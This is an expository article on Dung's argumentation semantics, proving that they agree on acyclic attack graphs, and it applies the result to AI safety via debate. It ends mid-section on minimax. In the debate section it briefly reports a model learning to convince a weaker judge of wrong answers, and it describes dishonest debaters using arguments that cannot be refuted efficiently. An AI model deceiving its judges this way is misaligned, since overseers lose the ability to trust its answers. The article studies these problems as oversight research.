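# Why argumentation semantics agree on acyclic attack graphs, and what that means for AI debate verdicts

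## Attack graphs, extensions and the AI debate game

Formal argumentation is a field between logic and computer science that studies which arguments a reasoner may accept when some of them conflict. Much of it builds on a 1995 model by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung that represents each argument as a point and each conflict as an arrow from one point to another. A rule called a semantics determines which arguments are accepted. A judge faces a similar problem in AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue and the judge decides whose claims to accept.

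*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) starts with an imaginary quarrel. Two speakers, I and A, come from countries at war and argue over who is blocking negotiations. Speaker I says that I's government cannot negotiate with A's because A's government does not recognise it. Speaker A answers that I's government does not recognise A's either. At this point neither can claim victory, because the same charge applies to both governments. Speaker I then adds that A's government is a terrorist government.

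The exchange relies on a common-sense rule that whoever brings about a state of affairs is responsible for it unless they had a justification. The terrorism charge gives I's government a justification for withholding recognition, so A's reply no longer makes that government responsible for the deadlock. If nobody says anything more, I has won. Dung's stated aim is to give a scientific account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and to find ways to implement it on a computer.

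Speaker I wins because A has no answer to the last remark, and because that remark attacks the one argument that stood in I's way. Dung's definitions let a reader check both conditions on a diagram. Dung clearly doesn't intend the saying literally, since it would then give every dispute to whoever talks longest.

### Attack graphs and admissible sets

An attack graph is a set of arguments with an arrow from each attacker to the argument it attacks (Dung calls it an "argumentation framework"). The quarrel has three arguments: *i1*, the opening complaint; *a*, the reply; and *i2*, the terrorism charge. Arguments *i1* and *a* attack each other, *i2* attacks *a*, and nothing attacks *i2*.

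The graph leaves out a lot, including whether A's government really is a terrorist one and whether that would excuse anything. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, place the graph in the middle of a three-stage process. Somebody first builds the arguments and attacks from what they know, then applies a semantics, then works out which conclusions the accepted arguments support. The three authors rightly warn against mistaking the middle stage for a full theory of argument, since no semantics can repair a graph with the wrong attacks in it.

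A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Every set, including the empty set, defends an argument that has no attackers.

The quarrel's three arguments make eight possible sets. Three of them contain a conflict, since they combine *a* with *i1* or *i2* or both. The other five are these:

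| Set | Arguments it defends | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | *i2* | yes |
| {*i1*} | *i1*, *i2* | yes |
| {*i2*} | *i1*, *i2* | yes |
| {*a*} | *i2* | no |
| {*i1*, *i2*} | *i1*, *i2* | yes |

The set {*a*} fails because *a* attacks *i1* in return but does not attack *i2*. The set {*i1*} passes because *i1* attacks its own attacker, and the definition lets an argument defend itself.

### Four kinds of extension

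Admissibility is a weak condition that the empty set always satisfies. Dung's semantics add further conditions. An extension is a set of arguments that are jointly acceptable under a semantics, and four kinds are relevant here.

A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. In the table, only {*i1*, *i2*} is admissible and has matching entries in the first two columns. Dung says complete extensions suit a confident reasoner who believes everything he can defend. Holding *i2* alone is coherent, but a person who holds it can already defend *i1* against *a*, so he has no reason to leave *i1* out.

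The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, and one can build it from nothing. Write F(S) for the set of arguments that S defends. Start with the empty set, apply F, and keep going until the result stops changing:

F(∅) = {*i2*}, F({*i2*}) = {*i1*, *i2*}, F({*i1*, *i2*}) = {*i1*, *i2*}.

A set defends every argument that its subsets defend, so the process only adds arguments, and on a finite graph it must stop. The set it stops at is the grounded extension. Each argument in it is either unattacked or defended by arguments added earlier, so every chain of defenders leads back to an unattacked argument.

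A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Neither {*i1*} nor {*i2*} is preferred, because the admissible set {*i1*, *i2*} contains both. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. {*i1*, *i2*} is stable because it attacks *a*, the only argument it leaves out. The quarrel therefore has {*i1*, *i2*} as its only extension of each of the four kinds, and speaker I wins under all of them.

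Baroni and colleagues show the difference between admissible and complete sets with an even simpler graph, a chain in which *x* attacks *y* and *y* attacks *z*. The set {*x*} is admissible but not complete, because it leaves out *z*, which *x* defends by attacking *y*. The set {*z*} is not admissible, because *z* does not attack *y*. Only {*x*, *z*} is complete, and it is also grounded, preferred and stable. Specialists call it reinstatement when an attacked argument becomes acceptable again because another argument defeats its attacker. Here *x* reinstates *z*, just as the terrorism charge reinstates *i1*.

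Every stable extension is preferred, because it attacks every argument outside itself. It therefore answers all its attackers, and adding any argument would create a conflict. Every preferred extension is complete, which follows from a short result that Dung calls the Fundamental Lemma. Suppose an admissible set S defends an argument *p* that it does not yet contain. If a member of S attacked *p*, S would have to attack that member to defend *p*, but S has no internal attacks. If *p* attacked itself or a member of S, S would have to attack *p*, which the first case rules out. So S can add *p* and remain admissible. A preferred extension cannot be enlarged in this way, so it must already contain every argument it defends.

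The grounded extension is a subset of every complete extension, and therefore of every preferred and stable one. Every attack graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension.

### Labelling arguments in, out or undecided

The same ideas have a second form that is easier to use by hand. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, gives each argument one of three labels. An argument is in if all its attackers are out, out if at least one attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. In the chain, *x* has no attackers and is in, so *y* is out, so *z* is in. In the quarrel, *i2* is in, *a* is out, and *i1* is in because its only attacker is out. (The quarrel contains a loop, but *i2* breaks it from outside.)

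The rule tests a finished labelling, and on some graphs several labellings pass. Caminada proved that the passing labellings correspond to the complete extensions, each consisting of the arguments labelled "in". The other semantics select from these labellings. The grounded extension comes from the one that leaves as much as possible undecided, preferred extensions from those that put as much as possible "in", and stable extensions from those that leave nothing undecided.

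To find the grounded labelling, Baroni and colleagues first label every unattacked argument "in" and every argument that those attack "out". They then label an argument "in" if all its attackers are "out", label everything the new "in" arguments attack "out", and repeat until they can add no more labels. Any argument still unlabelled is undecided.

### Where the semantics disagree

The Nixon diamond is the standard example of a graph on which the choice of semantics matters. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Here *q* is the argument that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and *r* is the argument that, because he was a Republican, he was not. The two arguments attack each other, and the graph contains no other arguments.

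Three labellings pass Caminada's test: *r* in and *q* out, *q* in and *r* out, and both undecided. The complete extensions are therefore {*r*}, {*q*} and the empty set, which is the grounded extension. The other two are preferred, and they are also stable because each attacks the one argument it leaves out.

The grounded semantics gives no answer to whether Nixon was a pacifist. The preferred and stable semantics each give two answers, so somebody still has to decide what to accept. One option is to accept every argument that appears in at least one extension, which means accepting both *r* and *q* even though no extension contains both. Another is to accept only the arguments that appear in every extension, which means accepting neither. Baroni and colleagues treat this decision as a separate, nontrivial step after the semantics.

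Even with the cautious option, the preferred semantics can accept an argument that the grounded semantics does not. Suppose *r* and *q*, which attack each other, both attack *c*, and *c* is the only attacker of *d*. Accepting either *r* or *q* means rejecting *c* and accepting *d*, so *d* belongs to both preferred extensions, {*r*, *d*} and {*q*, *d*}. The grounded extension is still empty, because every argument in this graph has an attacker and the construction needs an unattacked argument to start from. If *d* were the claim that decided a dispute, its defender would win under the preferred semantics and get no verdict under the grounded one.

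Under stable semantics, a graph can have no extension. One example is a graph whose only argument attacks itself, somewhat like an announcement that no announcement deserves belief. The only conflict-free set is the empty set, which is grounded and preferred. It is not stable, because a stable extension must attack every argument outside it, and the empty set attacks nothing. Having no stable extension is worse than having an empty one. A judge who accepted whatever appears in every stable extension would have to accept the self-attacking argument, because no extension leaves it out.

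Dung argues that a stable extension can be missing because of the situation being described, whereas many researchers in logic programming took its absence as a sign of a bug in how someone had written the problem down. In one of his counterexamples, each argument is a possible couple, and it is attacked when one partner would rather be with somebody else. Two people love each other, and three others love one another in a circle, so no pairing among the three can last. The graph has no stable extension, but its one preferred extension contains the happy couple, which is surely the right answer. The example is persuasive, and it counts against relying on stable semantics alone wherever somebody needs a verdict.

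### The debate game

People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task, or, if they cannot do the task themselves, by judging the system's attempts at it (a robot's backflip, say). Both methods run out when the work is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to go on supervising systems that know more than they do. The judge need not find the flaw in an answer unaided if a second system has every incentive to point it out. In its simplest version the game has five steps:

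1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge looks at the whole exchange and decides which system won.
5. The payoff is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge might be told to pick whichever system said "the most useful true thing". The debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. After training, the game can stop after the answers, without any debate. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, but they also argue, by analogy with complexity theory, that a debate between perfect players could settle far harder questions than its judge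 could alone.

Some later results have been encouraging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic to argue against it kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. This worked only after they capped the length of the critiques, because without a cap the critic soon won almost every time, regardless of the merits.

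How much debate helps also depends on the quality of the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helps human judges but has mixed effects on AI ones. In one setting, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90% and lowered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

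Theorists have worried more about dishonest debaters. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute. Under their rules, a debater must break a claim into sub-claims, and loses if the opponent shows that the claim is too sensitive to small errors in them.

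None of these judges computes an extension. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a language model reads the exchange and votes eight times, and the share of votes sets the payoff. Kovařík and Carey (2019) restated the debate game in the language of game theory in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They thought Dung's line of work "less relevant" to it because that work concentrates on reasoning in which people may retract claims, and because it takes the arguments and their structure as given, whereas they wanted to know how arguments relate to the world. The first reason seems weak, since a judge's opinion does swing back and forth as statements come in. The second is serious, because an attack graph can show that a claim survived but cannot record whether it is true.

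Still, a debate is easy to draw as an attack graph, and drawing it shows a choice that the judge's instruction leaves open. Irving and colleagues give the example of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, and each statement attacks only the one before it, the graph is a chain in which the expedited service is in, the passport objection is out, Bali is in and Alaska is out, so Bob wins under all four semantics.

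But Alaska and Bali are rival answers, so we could just as well model them as attacking each other. The grounded extension then contains only the remark about expedited service and leaves both destinations undecided, while there are two preferred extensions, one with Bali and one with Alaska. Bob no longer clearly wins, even though neither debater has said anything new.

Dung proved that the semantics cannot disagree in this way on a graph with no infinite chain of attackers. It is much less obvious that real debates produce such graphs, so when someone reads an AI debate as an attack graph, the winner may depend on which semantics they use.

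## Dung's theorem: one extension when no chain of attackers is endless

Dung calls an attack graph well-founded if it contains no infinite sequence of arguments *a0*, *a1*, *a2*, ... in which each argument after the first attacks the one before it. In such a graph, anyone who keeps moving from an argument to one of its attackers eventually reaches an argument that nothing attacks. Baroni and colleagues point out that the sequence may repeat arguments, so a graph with even one loop is not well-founded. In the Nixon diamond, for example, *q* and *r* attack each other, so the sequence can alternate between them forever.

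Dung's theorem is that every well-founded attack graph has exactly one complete extension, and that this extension is also grounded, preferred and stable. Since preferred and stable extensions are always complete, such a graph has exactly one of each, so rival extensions like those of the Nixon diamond can't arise. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, study how to merge several people's attack graphs into one. They value acyclic graphs because a decision that depends less on the choice of semantics is less controversial.

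The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dung's quarrel example contains a loop between *i1* and *a* and still has one extension of each kind. Researchers are still working out on which graphs with loops the semantics agree, most recently for the preferred and stable semantics in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026).

### Dung's proof

Dung argues by contradiction. Suppose that a well-founded graph has a grounded extension G that is not stable.

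1. Collect all the arguments that are outside G and that G does not attack, and call this set S. It has at least one member, since otherwise G would attack everything outside itself and be stable.
2. Pick any member *x* of S. G contains every argument it defends, and *x* is not in G, so G does not defend *x*. This means that *x* has an attacker *y* that G does not attack.
3. *y* is not in G either. If it were, G would attack *x*, and *x* would not be in S.
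4. So *y* is outside G and G does not attack it, which makes *y* a member of S.
5. By the same reasoning *y* has an attacker in S, that attacker has another, and so on for ever. A well-founded graph contains no such sequence, so G must be stable after all.

The Nixon diamond shows what happens when the condition fails. There G is empty, S is {*q*, *r*}, and each of the two arguments is the other's unanswered attacker. Young (2020) generalizes this pattern in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*. A graph is not well-founded exactly when it contains a non-empty set of arguments each of which has an attacker inside the set.

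Dung shows that G is stable but leaves out why there can be no other complete extension. Young supplies the reason. Let C be any complete extension. C contains G, because G is the smallest complete extension. Suppose C also contained an argument *z* outside G. Since G is stable, some member of G attacks *z*. That member is also in C, so one member of C would attack another, which cannot happen in a complete extension. Hence C is G. Every preferred or stable extension is complete, so it must be G too.

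This last step is valid on any graph, with or without loops. If the grounded extension is stable, all four semantics agree on it. The converse seems to hold too, although Young says it is false. If all four agree on the grounded extension, it is the only stable extension, and therefore stable. Young's counterexample is a graph with no stable extension, so the stable semantics does not agree with the others there. Baroni and colleagues treat the two conditions as equivalent and call a graph "determined" when its grounded extension is stable.

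### A proof that builds the labelling

Dung's proof establishes that the grounded extension is stable without giving anyone a way to find it. A proof by labelling does both jobs.

Suppose every attacker of an argument is already labelled "in" or "out". Under Caminada's rule, the argument must be in if all its attackers are out, and out if at least one is in. Exactly one of these conditions holds, so the argument gets exactly one label. An unattacked argument is in, because the condition that all its attackers are out holds trivially.

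It remains to show that every argument gets a label. Suppose one never does. Then at least one of its attackers never gets a label either, because an argument is labelled once all its attackers are. That attacker has an unlabelled attacker of its own, and so on without end, which is impossible in a well-founded graph. So every argument is labelled in or out. Each label was the only one possible, so no other labelling passes Caminada's test.

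The theorem follows from Caminada's correspondence between passing labellings and complete extensions. Since there is only one passing labelling, there is only one complete extension. That extension is grounded because it is the smallest, and preferred because it is also the largest. It is stable because no argument is labelled undecided.

Both proofs depend on the fact that, under Caminada's rule, an undecided argument always has an undecided attacker. Dung's set S contains exactly the arguments that the grounded labelling leaves undecided. He follows them back from attacker to attacker until he reaches a contradiction, whereas the labelling proof starts from the unattacked arguments and works forward.

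On a finite graph, the labelling is easy to carry out. Each argument has a level, which is the number of attacks in the longest chain of attackers leading to it. Unattacked arguments have level 0, and an attacker always has a lower level than the argument it attacks. Someone who labels the arguments in order of level will have labelled all of an argument's attackers before reaching it, so they never have to choose between labels and need to look at each attack only once.

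Infinite graphs can be well-founded too, but there the process may take more than a finite number of rounds. For example, an argument *p* may have infinitely many attackers, each at the end of its own chain, with chains of two arguments, four, six and so on. Every chain has a beginning, so the graph is well-founded. The last argument of each chain is out, so *p* is in. But if we build the grounded extension in rounds, starting from the empty set, some chains are still unsettled after any finite number of rounds, and *p* can't be added until all of them are settled. Dung showed that this delay can't happen if every argument has only finitely many attackers.

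### A seven-claim example

Suppose a city is debating whether to let lorries back onto an old bridge. The root claim, R, is the claim whose acceptance decides the debate. The proponent defends R and the opponent attacks it.

| Claim | Content | Attackers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Lorries can safely use the bridge again. | A, B | in |
| A | Last year's inspection found a cracked beam. | C | out |
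| B | The bridge failed its load test. | D, E | out |
| C | A contractor has since replaced that beam. | none | in |
| D | The bad reading came from a faulty sensor. | F | out |
| E | The test used twice the weight of any legal lorry. | none | in |
| F | A laboratory checked the sensor and found it sound. | none | in |

We assign the labels level by level. C, E and F have no attackers, so they are in. C attacks A and F attacks D, so A and D are out. B's attackers are D and E. D is out, so its attack has no effect, but E is in, and one attacker that is in is enough to put B out. Both attackers of R are out, so R is in.

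A claim that is "out" here fails as a reason for keeping lorries off the bridge, but it may still be true. The inspection may well have found a crack, and the bridge may well have failed its test.

The theorem implies that {C, E, F, R} is the only extension of each of the four kinds, and checking the definitions confirms that it is an extension of each kind. The graph has six attacks: A and B attack R, C attacks A, D and E attack B, and F attacks D. None of these attacks is between two members of the set, so the set is conflict-free. R is the only member with attackers, and the set defends it because C attacks A and E attacks B, so the set is admissible.

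To be complete, the set must also contain every argument it defends. It does, because the only arguments outside it are A, B and D, and no set can defend these, since each has an attacker that nothing attacks (C, E and F respectively).

The construction of the grounded extension starts from the empty set, which defends C, E and F. The set {C, E, F} defends its own members and R. The set {C, E, F, R} defends nothing new, so the construction stops there.

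The set is stable because C attacks A, E attacks B and F attacks D, and A, B and D are the only arguments outside it. It is also preferred because any larger set would include at least one of those three, and so would contain an attack.

The theorem does not guarantee a single admissible set, and this graph has ten. Eight are the subsets of {C, E, F}, including the empty set and {C, E, F} itself. The other two are {C, E, R} and {C, E, F, R}. Young observes that when the four semantics agree, their common extension contains every admissible set, as it does here. The proponent needs only C and E to defend R. F is in the common extension because no argument attacks it, even though it counts against one of the proponent's replies.

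If nobody mentions how heavy the test load was, E disappears from the graph. B's only remaining attacker is D, which is still out because F attacks it, so B is in and R is out. The single extension is now {B, C, F}, which attacks A, D and R. All four semantics agree on it, but the verdict is the opposite of the earlier one. If F disappeared as well, D would be in, B would be out, and R would be in again. A well-founded graph has only one verdict, but adding or removing one statement can reverse it.

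Baroni and colleagues describe a numbering that measures how far back a label depends on other labels. An unattacked argument gets 1. Any other argument labelled in gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, since all of them have to fail. An argument labelled out gets one more than the lowest number among its attackers labelled in, since one successful attack is enough. In the full bridge example, C, E and F get 1; A, B and D get 2; and R gets 3. Without E, B rises to 3 and R to 4, because the case against the bridge now depends on whether the sensor worked. Arguments on a loop get infinity if they can be accepted only by relying on their own counterattacks. On a finite acyclic graph every number is finite.

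### Claims that attack more than one other claim

The bridge graph is a tree, in which every claim except R attacks exactly one other claim. People often draw debates this way, but neither proof of the theorem requires a tree. A claim may attack several others, as long as no path of attacks leads back to the claim where it started.

Suppose the laboratory in F also examined the beam and found that the "crack" was only in the paint. F then attacks A as well as D. Its attack on A helps R, but its attack on D hurts R by protecting B. Dung calls an argument "controversial" with respect to another if it both indirectly attacks and indirectly defends it, so F is now controversial with respect to R. Controversial arguments can cause problems on graphs with loops, but here every label stays the same, because A already had one attacker that was in and now has two.

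Someone who prefers trees can always make one by copying each shared claim, along with everything that leads up to it, once for every place where it occurs. The copies all get the same label as the original, because a label depends only on the labels of the attackers. But the tree can be much larger than the graph. For example, a graph might have a root claim and twenty layers of two claims each, where both claims in the first layer attack the root and both claims in each later layer attack both claims in the layer before. That graph has 41 claims, but its tree has 2,097,151. A tree is therefore fine for thinking about a debate, but it can be a very inefficient way to store one.

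### Why "no loops" is not enough for infinite graphs

A finite attack graph is well-founded exactly when it is acyclic. A loop produces an endless sequence of attackers, since one can go round it forever. Young proves the converse by counting. If a graph has N arguments, the first N + 1 entries of an endless sequence must include some argument twice, and the stretch between its two appearances is a loop. Any actual debate is finite, so checking its attack graph for loops is enough to tell whether the graph is well-founded.

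The counting argument fails when there are infinitely many arguments. An example is an endless chain in which *a1* attacks *a0*, *a2* attacks *a1*, and so on. The chain has no loops, because every attack runs from a higher number to the next one down. But every argument in it is attacked, so the construction of the grounded extension has no argument to start from, and the extension is empty.

But the even-numbered arguments form a stable extension, since none of them attacks another and each odd-numbered argument has an even-numbered attacker right behind it. The odd-numbered arguments form another stable extension for the same reason. Both are preferred. As in the Nixon diamond, the only other complete extension is the empty set, because labelling any one argument in or out fixes the label of every other.

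Cutting the chain to a finite length restores a single extension, but the verdict on *a0* then depends on the last argument. *a0* is in if that argument has an even number and out if it has an odd number. Each argument added to the end reverses the verdict, so making the chain longer never settles it.

If every argument attacks all earlier ones, the graph again has no loop, but now it has no stable extension. Any two arguments conflict, so a conflict-free set has at most one member. The set {*a5*}, for example, attacks *a0* to *a4* but not *a6*, and every other single-member set also fails to attack the arguments after it. The empty set attacks nothing. No single argument can defend itself against later ones, so the empty set is the only admissible set. It is therefore complete, grounded and preferred, but not stable.

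This graph comes from a paradox named after the philosopher Stephen Yablo. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) uses it to introduce a study of paradoxes as graphs. The paradox is an infinite list of sentences, each of which says that all the later ones are false. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be false. But then the next sentence would be true, since everything after it is false. So none of them can be true, which would make the first one true. The arrows in that paper run the opposite way, from each sentence to the ones it denies, and reversing them turns what the paper calls a kernel into a stable extension. An argument that attacks itself is a paradox with a loop, and Yablo's list shows that an infinite graph can produce a paradox without one.

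Each argument has one attacker in the endless chain and infinitely many in Yablo's graph. The same paper cites a theorem by Richardson which, stated in terms of attacks, guarantees a stable extension whenever a graph has no loops of odd length and every argument has finitely many attackers. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one, since the endless chain meets both conditions and has two stable extensions.

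### Later semantics that also agree

Since 1995 researchers have proposed many more semantics, mostly to get better answers on graphs with loops. According to Baroni and colleagues, semi-stable, ideal and CF2 semantics agree with Dung's four on every finite acyclic graph. Eager and stage semantics do too. Except for CF2, the proofs are short given that the grounded extension G is the only complete extension and is stable.

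| Semantics | What it selects | Why the result is G |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-stable | complete extensions that leave as little as possible undecided | G is the only complete extension |
| Ideal | the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension | G is the only preferred extension, and it is admissible |
| Eager | the largest admissible set contained in every semi-stable extension | G is the only semi-stable extension, and it is admissible |
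| Stage | conflict-free sets that, together with what they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible | G covers the whole graph, and any conflict-free set that does so is stable, hence G |

Agreement with stage semantics is perhaps the most surprising, since a stage extension need not be admissible. Baroni and colleagues give an example in which *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, and *c* attacks itself. One of the two stage extensions is {*b*}, even though nothing attacks *a*. They find this behaviour hard to justify, and their objection seems right. It can't occur on a well-founded graph, because every argument there is either in G or attacked by a member of G.

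CF2 is meant to treat odd and even loops alike, which is impossible for a semantics that requires admissible sets. The procedure splits the graph into groups, placing two arguments together if each can be reached from the other by following the arrows. It then works through the groups in the direction of the attacks. In each group, it removes the arguments that earlier choices attack and repeats the splitting on what remains. When a group can't be split further, it selects a conflict-free set to which no other member of the group can be added without creating a conflict.

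On an acyclic graph, each group is a single argument. The procedure accepts that argument unless an accepted argument attacks it, which is the same rule the level-by-level labelling uses. A variant called stage2 differs from CF2 only in how it chooses arguments within a group, so it gives the same result when each group has only one argument.

The reasons in the table use only Dung's theorem, so they also hold for infinite well-founded graphs. CF2 and stage2 need more care. Baumann and Spanring, in *Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, studied whether extensions still exist and are still unique in infinite graphs. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)*, credit them with showing that semantics built like CF2 and stage2 do not reliably carry over to infinite graphs. According to *On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental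 Properties of Argumentation Semantics* (2020), a recursive definition can continue forever on some infinite graphs, leaving no definite answer to whether a given set is an extension.

That can't happen on an acyclic graph, where each group is a single argument. The CF2 condition then reduces to accepting exactly those arguments that no accepted argument attacks, which Dung proved is equivalent to the definition of a stable extension. So CF2 agrees with the other semantics on every well-founded graph, finite or infinite. It has two extensions on the endless chain and none on Yablo's graph.

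Naive semantics disagrees with the others even on small acyclic graphs. It accepts any conflict-free set that cannot grow without creating a conflict, and it ignores the direction of the attacks. In the chain where *x* attacks *y* and *y* attacks *z*, it accepts both {*y*} and {*x*, *z*}. In the bridge debate it accepts {A, B, F}, which includes both objections to the bridge, although nobody has answered C or E.

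## Three rules that pick the same winner: grounded labelling, minimax and the last unrefuted claim

The labelling of the bridge debate starts with all seven claims already made. In an actual debate, two sides choose what to say, each trying to win. We can compare labelling with debate by letting two people play a game on the attack graph.

The game starts with a token on the root claim. The players take turns moving the token from its current claim to one of that claim's attackers. Whoever cannot move loses. The proponent has just stated the root claim, so the opponent moves first.

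In the bridge debate, the opponent can answer R with A or B. The proponent answers A with C, and the opponent has no reply. The proponent can answer B with E, which wins at once, or with D, which loses because the opponent can reply with F.

The game ends when one side cannot answer the other's latest claim, and the side that made that claim wins. This last-unrefuted-claim rule picks the winner of a single line of play. The minimax value is the result when both sides play as well as possible. On a well-founded graph, the grounded labelling gives the same winner as minimax.

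The game is stricter than ordinary conversation because every move has to answer the latest claim. A proponent who tries D and is answered with F cannot go back and try E. Irving and colleagues want the same strictness in AI debate, where an agent that switches arguments has admitted defeat. In their holiday example, suppose Alice proposes Alaska, Bob answers with Bali, and Alice replies, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" They think Bob should then win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. They accept that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they care about behaviour after training, when both agents already use their best arguments.

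In *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher describe the game from the side of the player who moves first, the Skeptic, who tries to show that the starting argument fails. The other player is the Optimist. Most argumentation games instead describe a proponent trying to get an argument accepted. The reversal takes some getting used to, because an argument that is "out" now counts as a win for the player to move. But it turns the game into one that mathematicians have studied for over a century, so their results carry over. It also avoids a problem with the standard game for the grounded semantics, in which a winning strategy can take exponentially many steps compared with the size of the labelling it justifies.

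### Why the labels match the winners

We call a claim lost if the player who must answer it, not the player who made it, loses under best play, and won if the answering player wins. On a well-founded graph, a claim is in exactly when it is lost and out exactly when it is won. The proof is by induction, starting from the unattacked claims.

1. An unattacked claim is in. The player who must answer it has no move, so it is lost.
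2. Suppose the match holds for every attacker of *x*, and *x* is out. Then some attacker *y* is in, and therefore lost. The player who must answer *x* moves to *y*, and the other player now faces a lost claim. So *x* is won.
3. Suppose the match holds for every attacker of *x*, and *x* is in. Then every attacker is out, and therefore won. Wherever the player moves, the other player gets a won claim. So *x* is lost.
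4. If the match failed for some claim, it would have to fail for one of that claim's attackers too, then for an attacker of that attacker, and so on for ever. A well-founded graph contains no such sequence.

In the bridge debate R is in, so the player who must answer it, the opponent, loses.

The proof also covers infinite well-founded graphs, where every play ends but there may be no maximum length. In the earlier example, where chains of two, four, six and more arguments lead to *p*, the player who must answer *p* can make the game last as long as they like by choosing a long chain, but they always lose.

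If the graph has loops, a play may never end. Fraenkel (1997), in *Combinatorial Game Theory Foundations Applied to Digraph Kernels*, proved that every position in such a game is exactly one of won, lost or drawn. A position is won if the player to move can force a win, lost if the other player can, and drawn if both players can avoid losing forever. Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher, in *Winning by Numbers*, match these classes with the grounded labelling of any finite attack graph, where lost positions are labelled in, won positions out and drawn positions undecided.

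An undecided claim leads to a draw because none of its attackers is in and at least one is undecided. The player to move therefore cannot hand over a lost claim, but can always move to an undecided one, which leaves the other player in the same situation. In the Nixon diamond, the two players move the token back and forth between *q* and *r* forever. Play can't go on forever on a well-founded graph, because a play is a sequence of attackers and every such sequence ends.

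### The same rule in two fields

Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, put two one-line logic programs side by side:

defeated(X) ← attacks(Y, X), not defeated(Y)

win(X) ← move(X, Y), not win(Y)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Under the first rule, an argument X is defeated if some argument Y attacks it and Y is not defeated. Under the second, a position X is won if the player can move from X to a position Y that is not won for the next player. The second rule becomes the first if we replace "win" with "defeated" and treat a move from X to Y as an attack by Y on X.

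The first rule comes from Dung's 1995 paper, which states it in two lines. The second is a standard test case in database theory because it defines a word in terms of its own negation. Ludäscher and Xia found no earlier work that discussed the two rules together, which is surprising given how short they are.

A computer needs a convention for running a rule like this when the moves go round in a loop. The two most popular are the well-founded semantics (a separate idea from a well-founded graph) and the stable model semantics. The well-founded semantics marks each position true, false or undefined, and applied to the first rule it gives the grounded labelling. The stable model semantics allows only true and false, and it gives the stable extensions, of which a graph may have several or none. On a graph with no endless chain of attackers, both conventions give the same answer, which follows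 from Dung's theorem.

### The result of 1944

The connection is older than either program. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, much of which is about games in which players form coalitions and divide what they win. One division dominates another if some coalition can bring it about and every member of that coalition gets more from it. A solution is a set of divisions such that no division in the set dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it.

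If we read "dominates" as "attacks", this is the definition of a stable extension. Dung states the match as a theorem and illustrates solutions with a three-player game in which any two players can get 2 units between them, while a player alone gets nothing. One solution consists of the three divisions in which two players take 1 unit each. If somebody proposes 1.5, 0.5 and 0 instead, the second and third players can both do better by taking 1 each, so a member of the solution dominates the proposal.

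This game has infinitely many solutions, which is possible because domination can be cyclic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every game of this kind had at least one solution, but about twenty years later the mathematician Lucas constructed a ten-player game with none. Others have argued that Lucas's games describe meaningful economies, and Dung counts them as more evidence that stable extensions do not suit every system of arguments.

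The same book contains a theorem about kernels in graphs without cycles. A kernel is a set of points such that no arrow joins two members and every point outside the set has an arrow leading to a member. If the arrows are reversed, a kernel is a stable extension. According to *An introduction to graph theory* (2023), von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a graph with no cycles has exactly one kernel. So for finite graphs, the part of Dung's theorem about stable extensions was already half a century old when Dung published it. *More on discrete convexity* (2023) explains that the result matters to game theorists because it lets them solve any finite two-player game of this kind that has no cycles.

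The kernel also gives the winner a strategy, which is to move to a member of the kernel every time. The loser then has to move outside the kernel, because no member attacks another. The winner can always move back in, because at least one member attacks each claim outside it. These two properties are the defining conditions of a stable extension. *Generating Functions For Kernels of Digraphs* describes the winner as forcing the other player outside the kernel until that player has no move left. In the bridge debate, the kernel is {C, E, F, R}. The proponent starts on R, then answers A with C or B with E.

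### Minimax as arithmetic

Let *v*(*x*) be 1 if the side that stated *x* wins under best play, and 0 if it loses. The other side will answer *x* with whichever attacker is best for it, and one side's win is the other's loss. So

*v*(*x*) = 1 − max *v*(*y*), taken over all attackers *y* of *x*, where the maximum is 0 if *x* has no attackers.

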